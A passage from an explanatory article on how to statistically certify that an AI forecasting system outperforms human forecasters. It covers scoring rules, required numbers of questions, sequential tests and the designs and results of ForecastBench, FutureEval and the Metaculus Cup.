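where R is a bounded proper score between 0 and 1 on which higher is better, such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and each gains or loses according to the gap between their own score and the others'. Since a forecaster can't affect the others' scores, the best way to raise the chance of winning is to raise one's own expected score, which means being honest. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. The log score won't work here, because it has no upper limit on losses.

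The drawback is that a 50.5% chance is close to a coin toss. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no mechanism that rewards honest reporting can reliably do better with two forecasters and one event. With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most, a version they call I-ELF. If the events are independent and the forecasters believe they are, I-ELF still rewards honest reporting, and the probability that it picks the most accurate forecaster approaches one as the number of events grows.

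That approach can be very slow. A forecaster whose Brier score is 0.01 lower than its rival's, the margin in the foundation's claim, wins each lottery with a probability of 50.5%. It has only about a 62% chance of taking the prize after 1,000 events, and needs roughly 27,000 events to reach 95%. Comparing average scores directly wastes far less information. A sponsor could award the money using I-ELF, or pay everyone according to their score, while the certifier bases the verdict on the scores themselves. Contestants who care more about the money than the verdict would then have no incentive to exaggerate, but a company that sells forecasts probably cares more about the verdict and would still be tempted.

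## How many resolved questions are needed

A better forecaster can lose a contest through bad luck. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse simulated how often this happens. He gave each question a random true probability and drew its outcome accordingly. One forecaster always reported the true probability, and the others reported it with random noise added. A forecaster that was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions, and one with twice as much noise won about 8% of them. Even with 100 questions, which Bosse calls rather large for a typical tournament, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

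A certifier can work out how many questions are enough before anybody forecasts.

### Advantage and luck

Suppose the AI system states the true probability p of an event, and the human panel is off by d. If x is the outcome, the paired score difference (the panel's Brier score minus the system's) is

(p + d − x)² − (p − x)² = d² + 2d(p − x).

The system's expected advantage is d², because p − x averages zero. The other term is luck, with variance 4d²p(1 − p). If the true chance is 50% and the panel says 60%, the expected advantage is 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of the luck is 0.1, ten times the expected advantage.

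Luck averages out over many questions. Say the certifier will declare the system better only if its average advantage exceeds a threshold that an equally good system would pass 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test). The certifier also wants 80% *power*, which is the chance that the test detects an advantage of a given size if it exists. The average of n independent differences, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard error of σ/√n. The threshold lies 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the true advantage has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. So

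n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/(expected advantage)² ≈ 6.18 × 4p(1 − p)/d².

| True chance | Panel's forecast | Expected advantage | Questions needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.04 | 155 | 77 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 620 | 310 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 2,470 | 1,235 |
| 7% | 25% | 0.0324 | 50 | 3 or 4 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 2,450 | 24 |

Halving the panel's error quadruples the number of resolved questions needed, because the forecaster's advantage over the panel shrinks with the square of that error, while the variation in scores due to luck shrinks only in proportion to it.

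The last row shows how hard it is to verify skill at forecasting disasters. A panel that says 2% when the true probability is 1% has doubled the risk, but detecting this takes about 2,450 questions. Around 24 of the events would happen, where the panel expected 49, and the system scores better than the panel if fewer than 37 do. Using the log score doesn't reduce the number of questions. It leads to the same formula for small errors, and in this case it requires about 3,100 questions.

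For the two forecasts for colds, 7% and 25%, only 50 questions would be enough if the system were right and the panel were that far off every time. But 50 is a rough figure, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor with only three or four events.

One reader of Bosse's post asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions are too few to detect it. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. By the formula, a 100-question contest at even odds has only about a 26% chance of detecting an error of that size, which could easily change whether the foundation funds a project.

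Some published comparisons have been much smaller than that. One study, in which a group of language models rivalled a human crowd, used about 30 questions. Both Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, and *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) point out its low statistical power. When the true probability of each event is 50%, 30 questions give 80% power only against a rival whose forecasts are off by at least 45 percentage points.

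The contest would need to be far larger still if the two forecasters answered different questions. Suppose the true chance is 10% and the panel says 20%. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the certifier needs about 220. If they answer separate sets, the luck in one score no longer cancels the luck in the other, and each forecaster needs about 5,600 questions, even if all of them are equally hard. Lu reports Brier scores of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.1386 for o3-pro, each with a standard error of about 0.01. If those scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about four times the gap itself.

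### When neither forecaster is exactly right

The table assumes that the system's forecasts equal the true probabilities, which is not the case for any real system. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, the panel is always off by 10 percentage points and the system by 8. The system's expected advantage is 0.1² − 0.08², or 0.0036. If the directions of the two errors are independent, the forecasts are 18 points apart half the time and 2 points apart the other half, and the certifier needs about 7,800 questions. If the errors are always in the same direction, so that the panel forecasts 60% when the system forecasts 58%, about 190 questions are enough. The expected advantage is the same in both cases, but luck affects the difference in scores much less when the forecasts are close together.

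The number of questions needed depends on how far apart the two forecasts are and how much better one is. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove in *Foresight Arena* that the variance of the paired difference is 4p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the forecasts, where p is the true probability of the event. This holds whichever forecast is closer to the truth. For events with a 50% chance and a gap of 15 points, which they consider typical, they calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392 questions and detecting 0.005 takes 5,567. If the events had a 10% chance instead, detecting an advantage of 0.01 would take about 500.

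In a simulation with 350 questions, three of the artificial forecasters based their forecasts on the true probabilities. All three scored better than the simulated market price, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

A certifier who has already run one contest can estimate the luck from its results. In spring 2026, a team of AI systems finished 1.25 points behind a team of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves as true is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability divided by the Pros', so 1.25 points means that the Pros gave the actual outcomes about 1.3% more probability. The 95% confidence interval was 3.62 points either side, on 99 questions. That implies a standard error of 1.82 and a standard deviation of about 18.2 points per question. If the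 true gap is 1.25 points, confirming it takes

6.18 × (18.2/1.25)² ≈ 1,300 questions,

or 13 contests of the same size.

The required number used to be higher. The previous contest in the series had an interval of about ±8.6 points on 93 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points. At that standard deviation, confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 6,900 questions. The AI team's forecasts presumably moved closer to the Pros' between the two contests, which shrank both the gap and the standard deviation.

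### Questions that share a cause

All these numbers are for independent questions. But a certifier might write ten questions about one war, on the oil price, shipping insurance, airline profits and so on. If the system thinks a ceasefire is more likely than the panel does, a single ceasefire could let it beat the panel on most of the ten.

Statisticians account for this with the *design effect*. If questions come in clusters of m, and the paired differences within a cluster correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

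1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The algebra is the same as for averaging the correlated errors of several people. With ten clusters of ten questions and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 100 questions count as about 27 independent ones. Writing more questions about the same ten subjects hardly helps. With 100 questions in each cluster, all 1,000 count as about 33.

Weak correlations also matter if they extend across the whole set. A recession, or unexpectedly fast progress in AI, might affect nearly every question a little. If every pair among 1,000 questions has a correlation of just 0.02, the set provides about as much information as 48 independent questions.

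The relevant correlation is between the score differences, not between the outcomes. If the two forecasters give the same forecast for the oil price, the oil question adds no noise to the comparison, even if the price closely follows the course of the war. If the system is more optimistic than the panel about some consequences of the war and more pessimistic about others, its gains and losses from luck partly cancel.

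Collecting more forecasts on the same questions is an especially tempting way to inflate the sample size. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) aimed to collect 19,000 forecasts from each model on just 100 questions. Its statistical analysis accounted for the repetition by giving each question its own baseline. Repeated forecasts reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but the results still depend on luck in how those 100 questions resolved.

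Metaculus gave less weight to some questions in its tournament for AI systems because they were likely to resolve together. A certifier can also average the differences within each cluster and treat every cluster as one observation. Both methods require someone to notice the shared cause, preferably before the results are in. Asking about many different subjects is safer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve varied questions, since earlier automated sets relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices. The system can produce many questions, but the events they cover can still share causes.

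### Many entrants and lucky winners

If 100 systems that are exactly as good as the panel all take a one-sided 5% test, about five of them will pass. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of systems. Each system then has to pass at the 0.05% level, which takes about 2.8 times as many questions for the same power.

A milder correction, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. It ranks the p-values (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest. The cutoff is the largest p-value that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and every result with a p-value at or below the cutoff passes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* used this method after six prompts seemed to improve accuracy, and one to reduce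 it, at the uncorrected 5% level.

Certifying a tournament's winner is riskier. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. For example, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with 15 points 78% of the time. But the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

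Aldous explains this with a simpler case, in which every event has even odds. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25 in total squared error. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Less accurate contestants have higher expected scores, but their scores also vary more. Among 300 contestants, someone will happen to err in the direction of the outcomes, and the winning score will be around 23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

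The paradox weakens when no forecaster is close to perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might guess. He also assumed that contestants err independently, which he admits is unrealistic because real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. These shared errors make a weaker forecaster less likely to win by luck.

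The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test it on another. Metaculus selected the AI systems for its team using only questions that the Pros had not answered, so the systems' luck in the selection round could not affect the comparison with the Pros.

Open contests have the further problem that entrants skip questions, and a system that answers only the easy ones gets a flattering average. Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to correct for this. In the standard version, the chance that person i answers item j correctly is

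1/(1 + exp[−a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)]),

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the person's ability, b<sub>j</sub> the item's difficulty, and a<sub>j</sub> how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. A simpler version for forecasts treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and luck, and estimates the skills and difficulties together from everyone's scores.

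These models make it possible to compare systems that share only some of their questions, and to find questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones, but they cannot replace a large number of outcomes. If both forecasters answered every question, the difficulties cancel and the simple version gives the average paired difference. The models can also rate a question as difficult only because its outcome was unlikely, since everybody then gets a bad score even if they all stated the right probability. And they usually treat skill as a single quantity, so a system that is good at forecasting elections and bad at forecasting epidemics would get one ability score for both.

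### Looking before the contest is over

Anyone can check a public leaderboard every week and announce a victory as soon as the lead becomes statistically significant. But the 5% error rate of an ordinary test applies only to a single look at a number of questions fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, a two-sided 5% test has about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good forecasters at least once, and that chance approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely.

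*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) replaces the ordinary interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each question, constructed so that with 95% probability every one of them contains the true average difference up to that point. The certifier can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. In the paper's simulations, the chance that at least one ordinary interval had missed the true value rose well above 5% and kept rising, while the confidence sequence never missed it.

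The same mathematics gives a running measure of evidence, which one can think of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is better than the panel. After t questions it is

E<sub>t</sub> = exp[λ Σ δ<sub>i</sub> − ψ(λ) Σ (δ<sub>i</sub> − γ<sub>i</sub>)²].

Here δ<sub>i</sub> is the system's advantage on question i, γ<sub>i</sub> is a guess at that advantage based on earlier questions, and λ sets the size of the bets. The penalty ψ(λ) is about λ²/2 when λ is small. If the system is no better than the panel, the expected wealth is at most $1 whenever the gambler stops, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The likelihood ratio between two forecasters obeys a similar limit, but this version works with the Brier score and doesn't require either forecaster's probabilities to be correct.

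Choe and Ramdas tried the method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds had a better Brier score by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and it took roughly 10,000 games for the confidence sequence to show that they were better. Few subjects other than sport and weather offer that many comparable questions in a decade.

Allowing the certifier to stop at any time requires a wider interval. In the simplest case, with a known variance and a boundary tuned to the planned number of questions, the interval is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many questions. But if the system's advantage is larger than expected, the certifier can stop before using all of them.

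The certifier must also check which hypothesis the test rejects. In some sequential tests, the null hypothesis is that the system is never better than the panel. Choe and Ramdas describe a forecaster who is much worse than its rival on six days of the week and slightly better on the seventh. With enough data, such a test will correctly reject the null hypothesis, and a careless reader will conclude that the worse forecaster is better overall. Their method instead tests the average difference in score between the two forecasters.

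### Better, no worse, or equally good

A certifier also has to decide what to test for. A *superiority* test asks whether the system is better than the panel, or better by some minimum margin. A *non-inferiority* test asks whether it is at most slightly worse, and an *equivalence* test asks whether the two are within a small margin of each other in both directions. Using the standard deviation from Metaculus' spring contest and a margin of two points, the numbers for 80% power are:

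| Claim | What the data must rule out | True gap assumed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The system is no better | System ahead by 2 points | 510 |
| Non-inferiority | The system is worse by 2 points or more | None | 510 |
| Equivalence | Either is better by 2 points or more | None | 710 |

Finding no significant difference establishes none of these claims. Metaculus warns that its spring result is not a tie, because 99 questions are too few to conclude that the true gap is zero. The result does rule out, at the one-sided 5% level, that the AI team was worse by more than about 4.3 points. The organisers could therefore have certified non-inferiority if they had set a margin of five points in advance, but not with a margin of two points.

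A non-significant result can be mistaken for parity. In an earlier contest, in the last quarter of 2024, the Pros' lead over the best AI system was not statistically significant (Metaculus reports p = 0.079, on 122 questions), but the Pros clearly won the next two contests. Some claims of parity rest on even fewer questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a live test of one AI forecaster against market prices on 64 questions, and reports that the forecaster's developers considered this too few to tell the two apart.

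If "no significant difference" counts as success, a developer does best by asking as few questions as possible. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests remove that incentive, because a contest with few questions produces a wide confidence interval that fails to exclude the margin. But whoever sets the margin must do so before seeing the results, or they could pick one that the interval excludes.

The appropriate claim depends on the buyer. A foundation that can get a forecast from software in five minutes might reasonably settle for non-inferiority, because the software would save it the cost of a panel. Claiming that a system is *better* than the best humans requires showing superiority, and the foundation's version of that claim also requires a margin of at least 0.01. If the true advantage is exactly 0.01, the system will pass a 5% test only 5% of the time, however many questions are used.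 If the true advantage is 0.02, the test has to distinguish 0.02 from 0.01. With even odds and forecasts 15 points apart, that again takes about 1,400 questions.

### Ten years per question

Suppose the certifier starts in January 2027 and every question takes ten years to resolve. If 1,400 independent questions were available, the forecasters could answer them all that month and the certifier would have a verdict in January 2037. If the certifier can find only 100 independent questions a year, it asks the last batch in January 2040, and that batch resolves in January 2050. The developer would have to keep the 2027 version of the system running unchanged until 2040 to answer the questions.

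Early results would be misleading. A question about whether something will happen by 2037 resolves as true on the day it happens, but it can usually resolve as false only at the end. Nearly all the questions resolved in the first few years would therefore be ones where the event happened. A panel that forecast 25% would outscore a system that forecast 7% on every one of these, even if 7% was exactly right. Scoring only questions with a fixed resolution date avoids this bias, but then there are no results for ten years.

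Anytime-valid tests are also much less appealing here. The standard version assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast, but a certifier using ten-year questions would collect forecasts for a decade before seeing the first outcome. Choe and Ramdas offer more conservative tests for delayed outcomes, but they describe finding a more powerful test, and a confidence sequence for the average difference, as challenging open problems.

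A large advantage would still show up in time. If the system were right and the panel 18 points too high, as in the example about colds, about 50 independent questions would be enough to show that the system was better, and about 100 to show that it was better by at least 0.01.

Small advantages are much harder to verify, because questions that run through the same decade are affected by the same recessions, wars and inventions. If every pair of questions in a period correlates at 0.02, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than 50 independent questions, so matching 1,400 independent questions would take at least 28 separate periods. That means seven years for three-month questions and 280 years for ten-year questions. The 0.02 is only an illustration. The true correlation could be lower for a well-chosen set, or higher over ten years than over three months, since slow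 trends have more time to affect all the questions.

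## Running the contest against the best humans

Questions that resolve within months are easier to start with, and by December 2026 three public contests between people and AI systems had published results on them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus runs the other two. FutureEval sets a team of AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, against a team of Pro Forecasters, and the Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and bots share a leaderboard.

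| Design choice | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions for both sides | Only in 2024 | Yes | Yes, but entrants can skip some |
| Human forecasts that bots can see | Market prices | None from the Pros | The crowd forecast on the site |
| Human benchmark | 39 superforecasters, July 2024 | 10 Pros, every season | Whoever enters |
| Who faces whom | Single systems against the human median | Team against team | Individuals |
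| Latest result | No detectable difference | Pros ahead by 0.26 points, not significant | Bots first, second and fifth |

### The same questions at the same time

In the cleanest design, both sides answer the same questions and the organisers score the forecasts each side holds at the same moment. Metaculus uses this design in FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus mainly scores the forecast held at one fixed time, so nobody gains by waiting for more news.

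The Cup instead gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. That is also fair, but it also measures how quickly forecasters react to news, and a bot can reread the news every hour while a person has to sleep. Good Judgment wants contests to include updating. A foundation that asks once and then decides needs only a single forecast, so the fixed time suits it better.

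ForecastBench's organisers first compared people with language models in 2024, using the same questions for both. AI systems that have entered since then have answered different questions. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which the organisers generate from templates and data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions*, which they take from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where a market or a crowd has already put a probability on the event. The 39 superforecasters have forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous and unreviewed analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that 57 of the market questions and 521 of the dataset questions they answered have resolved. AI systems have answered as many as 3,076 questions in other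 rounds.

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the Institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score,

averaged over the questions that the forecaster answered. Superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. By August 2026, the adjusted score of Cassi AI's system was −0.0220 on its own questions. The market serves as a common opponent, and Cassi beat it by slightly more.

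That works only if a given lead over the market is equally hard to achieve on both sets of questions. Dominus finds that it isn't in general. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters look better relative to the market on uncertain questions. This effect can be twice as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market. But it is weaker among strong forecasters, and the superforecasters had an ordinary mix of questions, so correcting for the mix moves their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Changes in the markets since 2024 are harder to correct for. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, a given lead is harder to achieve today, and the comparison favors the superforecasters.

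The small human sample is a bigger problem. The 95% intervals Dominus gives imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each side's adjusted score. Since the two sides answered separate questions, the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.012, more than twice the gap itself. Testing the AI systems on more questions can't fix this, because the 57 human questions would still contribute a standard error of about 0.009 even if Cassi's score had no uncertainty. A system would need a true advantage of about 0.021 on market questions to have an 80% chance of showing that it was better, and the superforecasters' own lead over the market is smaller than that.

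### What the entrants can see

A system that sees the human forecasts can match them without skill, so FutureEval's organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. By contrast, on market questions, ForecastBench's organisers show every forecaster, human or machine, the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters also used this price, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

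Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices, which it calls the copying problem. The Institute had itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

A copier's score is easy to calculate. ForecastBench publishes scores on a scale where higher is better:

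index = 100 × [1 − √(adjusted score + C)],

where C is the market price's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769 in August 2026. Someone who says 50% every time would score about 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9, and submitting the more recent price from the due date would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying alone does not account for either score.

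The displayed price may account for much of the rest of the leaderboard. In August, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than copying that price would have. The Institute's own simple baseline models, which have no access to news, typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Even with the price, they scored slightly lower than copying it would have.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and reports that 442 were significantly worse than the price they were shown, while none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The first figure overstates how badly entrants did, because the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the displayed price (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entrant who copied the displayed price exactly would be expected to score 0.008 worse than the price used in the test. Some of the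 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they were shown.

Without the correction, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark before there were any results. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it led the leaderboard, largely on the same questions, so selecting the winner still biases its p-value downward.

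Good Judgment's objection matters more for questions without an active market, such as whether colds will halve by 2040, because a forecaster has no price to start from. A contest in which everyone starts from a good price tests whether a system can improve on other people's work. That skill is useful, but the foundation would also be paying for the initial forecast.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and referred to market trackers in its written rationale. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. This is weak evidence at best, because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year and the newspaper ran its test on past decisions.

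Hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots does not stop the Pros from consulting AI systems. One forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. If the Pros do the same, their use of AI could explain some of the recent convergence between people and bots.

### A human benchmark from 2024

The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its main evidence was that it could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry.

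A p-value of 0.41 does not mean there is a 41% chance of parity. The Institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than outperformance. It also said that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with people who last forecast in 2024 relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

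The evidence is stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. The Institute gives this result limited weight because language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates. It was more impressed that Cassi had passed the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. The overall score is a simple average of the two parts, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

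Changes in the pool of questions can also look like changes in skill. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. The pool had become harder, which raised C by about 37%. Anyone who compared a bot's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have underrated the bot.

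A benchmark from 2024 also misses any changes in human forecasters since then. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. Much better assistants now exist, so a superforecaster may be a stronger opponent in 2026 than in 2024. A certifier therefore has to decide whether the human side may use AI. For a buyer who would otherwise hire a panel, the fair comparison is with the panel as it would actually work, probably with AI tools.

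The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which Alexander published on 19 November after talking to people at the Institute, still relied on the earlier results. Good Judgment has already said that another one-off round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates, a range of horizons, questions from decision-makers and a public dashboard. That would be a better test, though it would also favour the way Good Judgment's forecasters work.

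### Ten bots against ten Pros

FutureEval's human benchmark is much more up to date, because Metaculus recruits Pros again for each comparison. The organisers combine ten Pros' forecasts into one and ten bots' forecasts into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions and the average distribution for numerical ones. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
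|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The change between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is 18.8 points, about four times its standard error, which is far too large to be luck.

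The summer score isn't evidence of further progress. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the gap and says that the change since spring was not significant either. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, and the approximate interval in the last row uses that standard error. The summer gap is closer to zero, but the result rules out only a human lead of more than about 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 in spring. It is therefore weaker evidence that bots are nearly as good as the humans.

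Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions in spring, but the teams finished close because many of the bots' wins were larger. The 64% doesn't show that the Pros were better forecasters, because counting wins is not a proper score. If an event has a 10% chance, and the bots forecast 10% and the Pros 5%, the Pros will win nine times out of ten despite having the worse forecast. The pattern does suggest that the bots came close to the Pros by doing much better on a fairly small number of questions.

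The bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and better on numerical ones (3.47). There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones, so Metaculus advises readers not to rely on these differences.

Individually, the Pros still lead. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together on the spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished above the tenth. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Averaging therefore seems to help the bots more than the Pros, as expected if bots make larger errors that differ from one bot to the next.

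The bot team's score depends heavily on which bots are in it. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, performance began to fall once the team had more than ten members. A claim that "AI" has drawn level with the Pros therefore applies only to the small group of bots that did best on the bot-only questions.

The foundation, however, would be buying one system and comparing it with a panel. The closest match to that comparison is the spring result for the top bot alone against the team of Pros. The bot scored −4.51, which means it gave the actual outcomes about 4% less probability than the Pros did. The deficit is small and, on 99 questions, could well be luck, but a certifier should quote it instead of the bot team's −1.25 when the customer is buying a single product.

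### Skipped questions and late entries

Bots crash, run out of money or misread a question, and people go on holiday. The organisers need to decide in advance how to score a missing forecast, because otherwise entrants can choose which questions count towards their score.

In the individual FutureEval rankings, a skipped question adds zero to an entrant's total, the same score as matching the average rival. A bot therefore gains by skipping questions on which it is likely to do worse than average, but a good bot loses points by skipping. Preseen-Chestnut's average score in the spring ranking of Pros and bots would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. That might be unfair to the bot, but ranking by average score would reward entrants that were lucky on a few questions. When a member of one of the two teams misses a question, Metaculus combines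 the forecasts of the team's other members.

ForecastBench is stricter, requiring a system to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and entering 50% for any missing forecast. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, more than three times the market's average, so skipping market questions rarely improves a system's score. This seems the better rule for certification because it gives every system a reason to answer and keeps the questions the same for both sides.

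Rankings can look very different once casual entrants are left out. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, the best of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. Only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and 33rd place among them is below the middle.

Certification also requires a fixed list of entrants. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the programme, describes the seasonal bot tournament as always open. Open entry helps attract new ideas, but the organisers know which ten bots make up the team only once the season's bot-only questions have resolved. The team's spring score is therefore better than a customer could have obtained by guessing in January which bots would do best.

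Developers can also enter several versions, and each extra one gives them another chance to rank high by luck. Preseen had two bots in the spring top ten, and Torchcast had the three highest entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. The Institute makes systems wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, but even then only about 70% of those in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A certifier could require each developer to name one version before the first question opens and leave it unchanged until the last forecast is in.

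### First, second and fifth

On 5 September 2026, bots took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup. It was the first time a bot had won. Jeffrey Liang of Texas, whose bot came first, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The result is good evidence that bots are now serious competitors, but weak evidence that they are better than the best people. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Cup has about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. In Aldous's simulations of a much larger tournament, with 100 questions, the best forecaster never won. Liang's success against better-funded rivals could mean that money adds little to a forecasting bot or that the order at the top was mostly luck, and fifty questions are too few to tell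 which.

Three bots in the top five are harder to dismiss as luck than one, but how much harder depends on how many bots entered. Suppose there were 50 serious entrants, all equally good. If ten of them were bots, bots would take at least three of the top five places about 5% of the time. If twenty were bots, it would happen about 31% of the time. Both figures assume that the entrants' luck is independent. But many bots use the same few language models and read the same news, so they probably tend to differ from the human forecasts in the same direction, and several rise together when that direction turns out to be right.

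The human opponents may not have been the best available either. Human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, and the Hindustan Times notes that those who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. No panel of Pros or superforecasters was required to answer every question. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches and says they don't show that bots equal human forecasters. This caution is more convincing because the forecaster has more reason than most to overstate the result.

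In the same season's FutureEval, which had a committed human team, individual Pros took the top four places. Both results are compatible with bots that are about as good as strong human forecasters, since such bots will sometimes finish first in a contest of fifty questions.

### Trading profits

Some developers offer their profits on prediction markets as evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on the exchange Kalshi had grown 6% since June from an initial $100,000. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months.

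In principle, trading profits can be as good a measure as a proper score. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs r, and the opposite contract costs 1 − r. A trader who believes the chance is p can spend a share p of their money on the first and the rest on the second. Their wealth is then multiplied by

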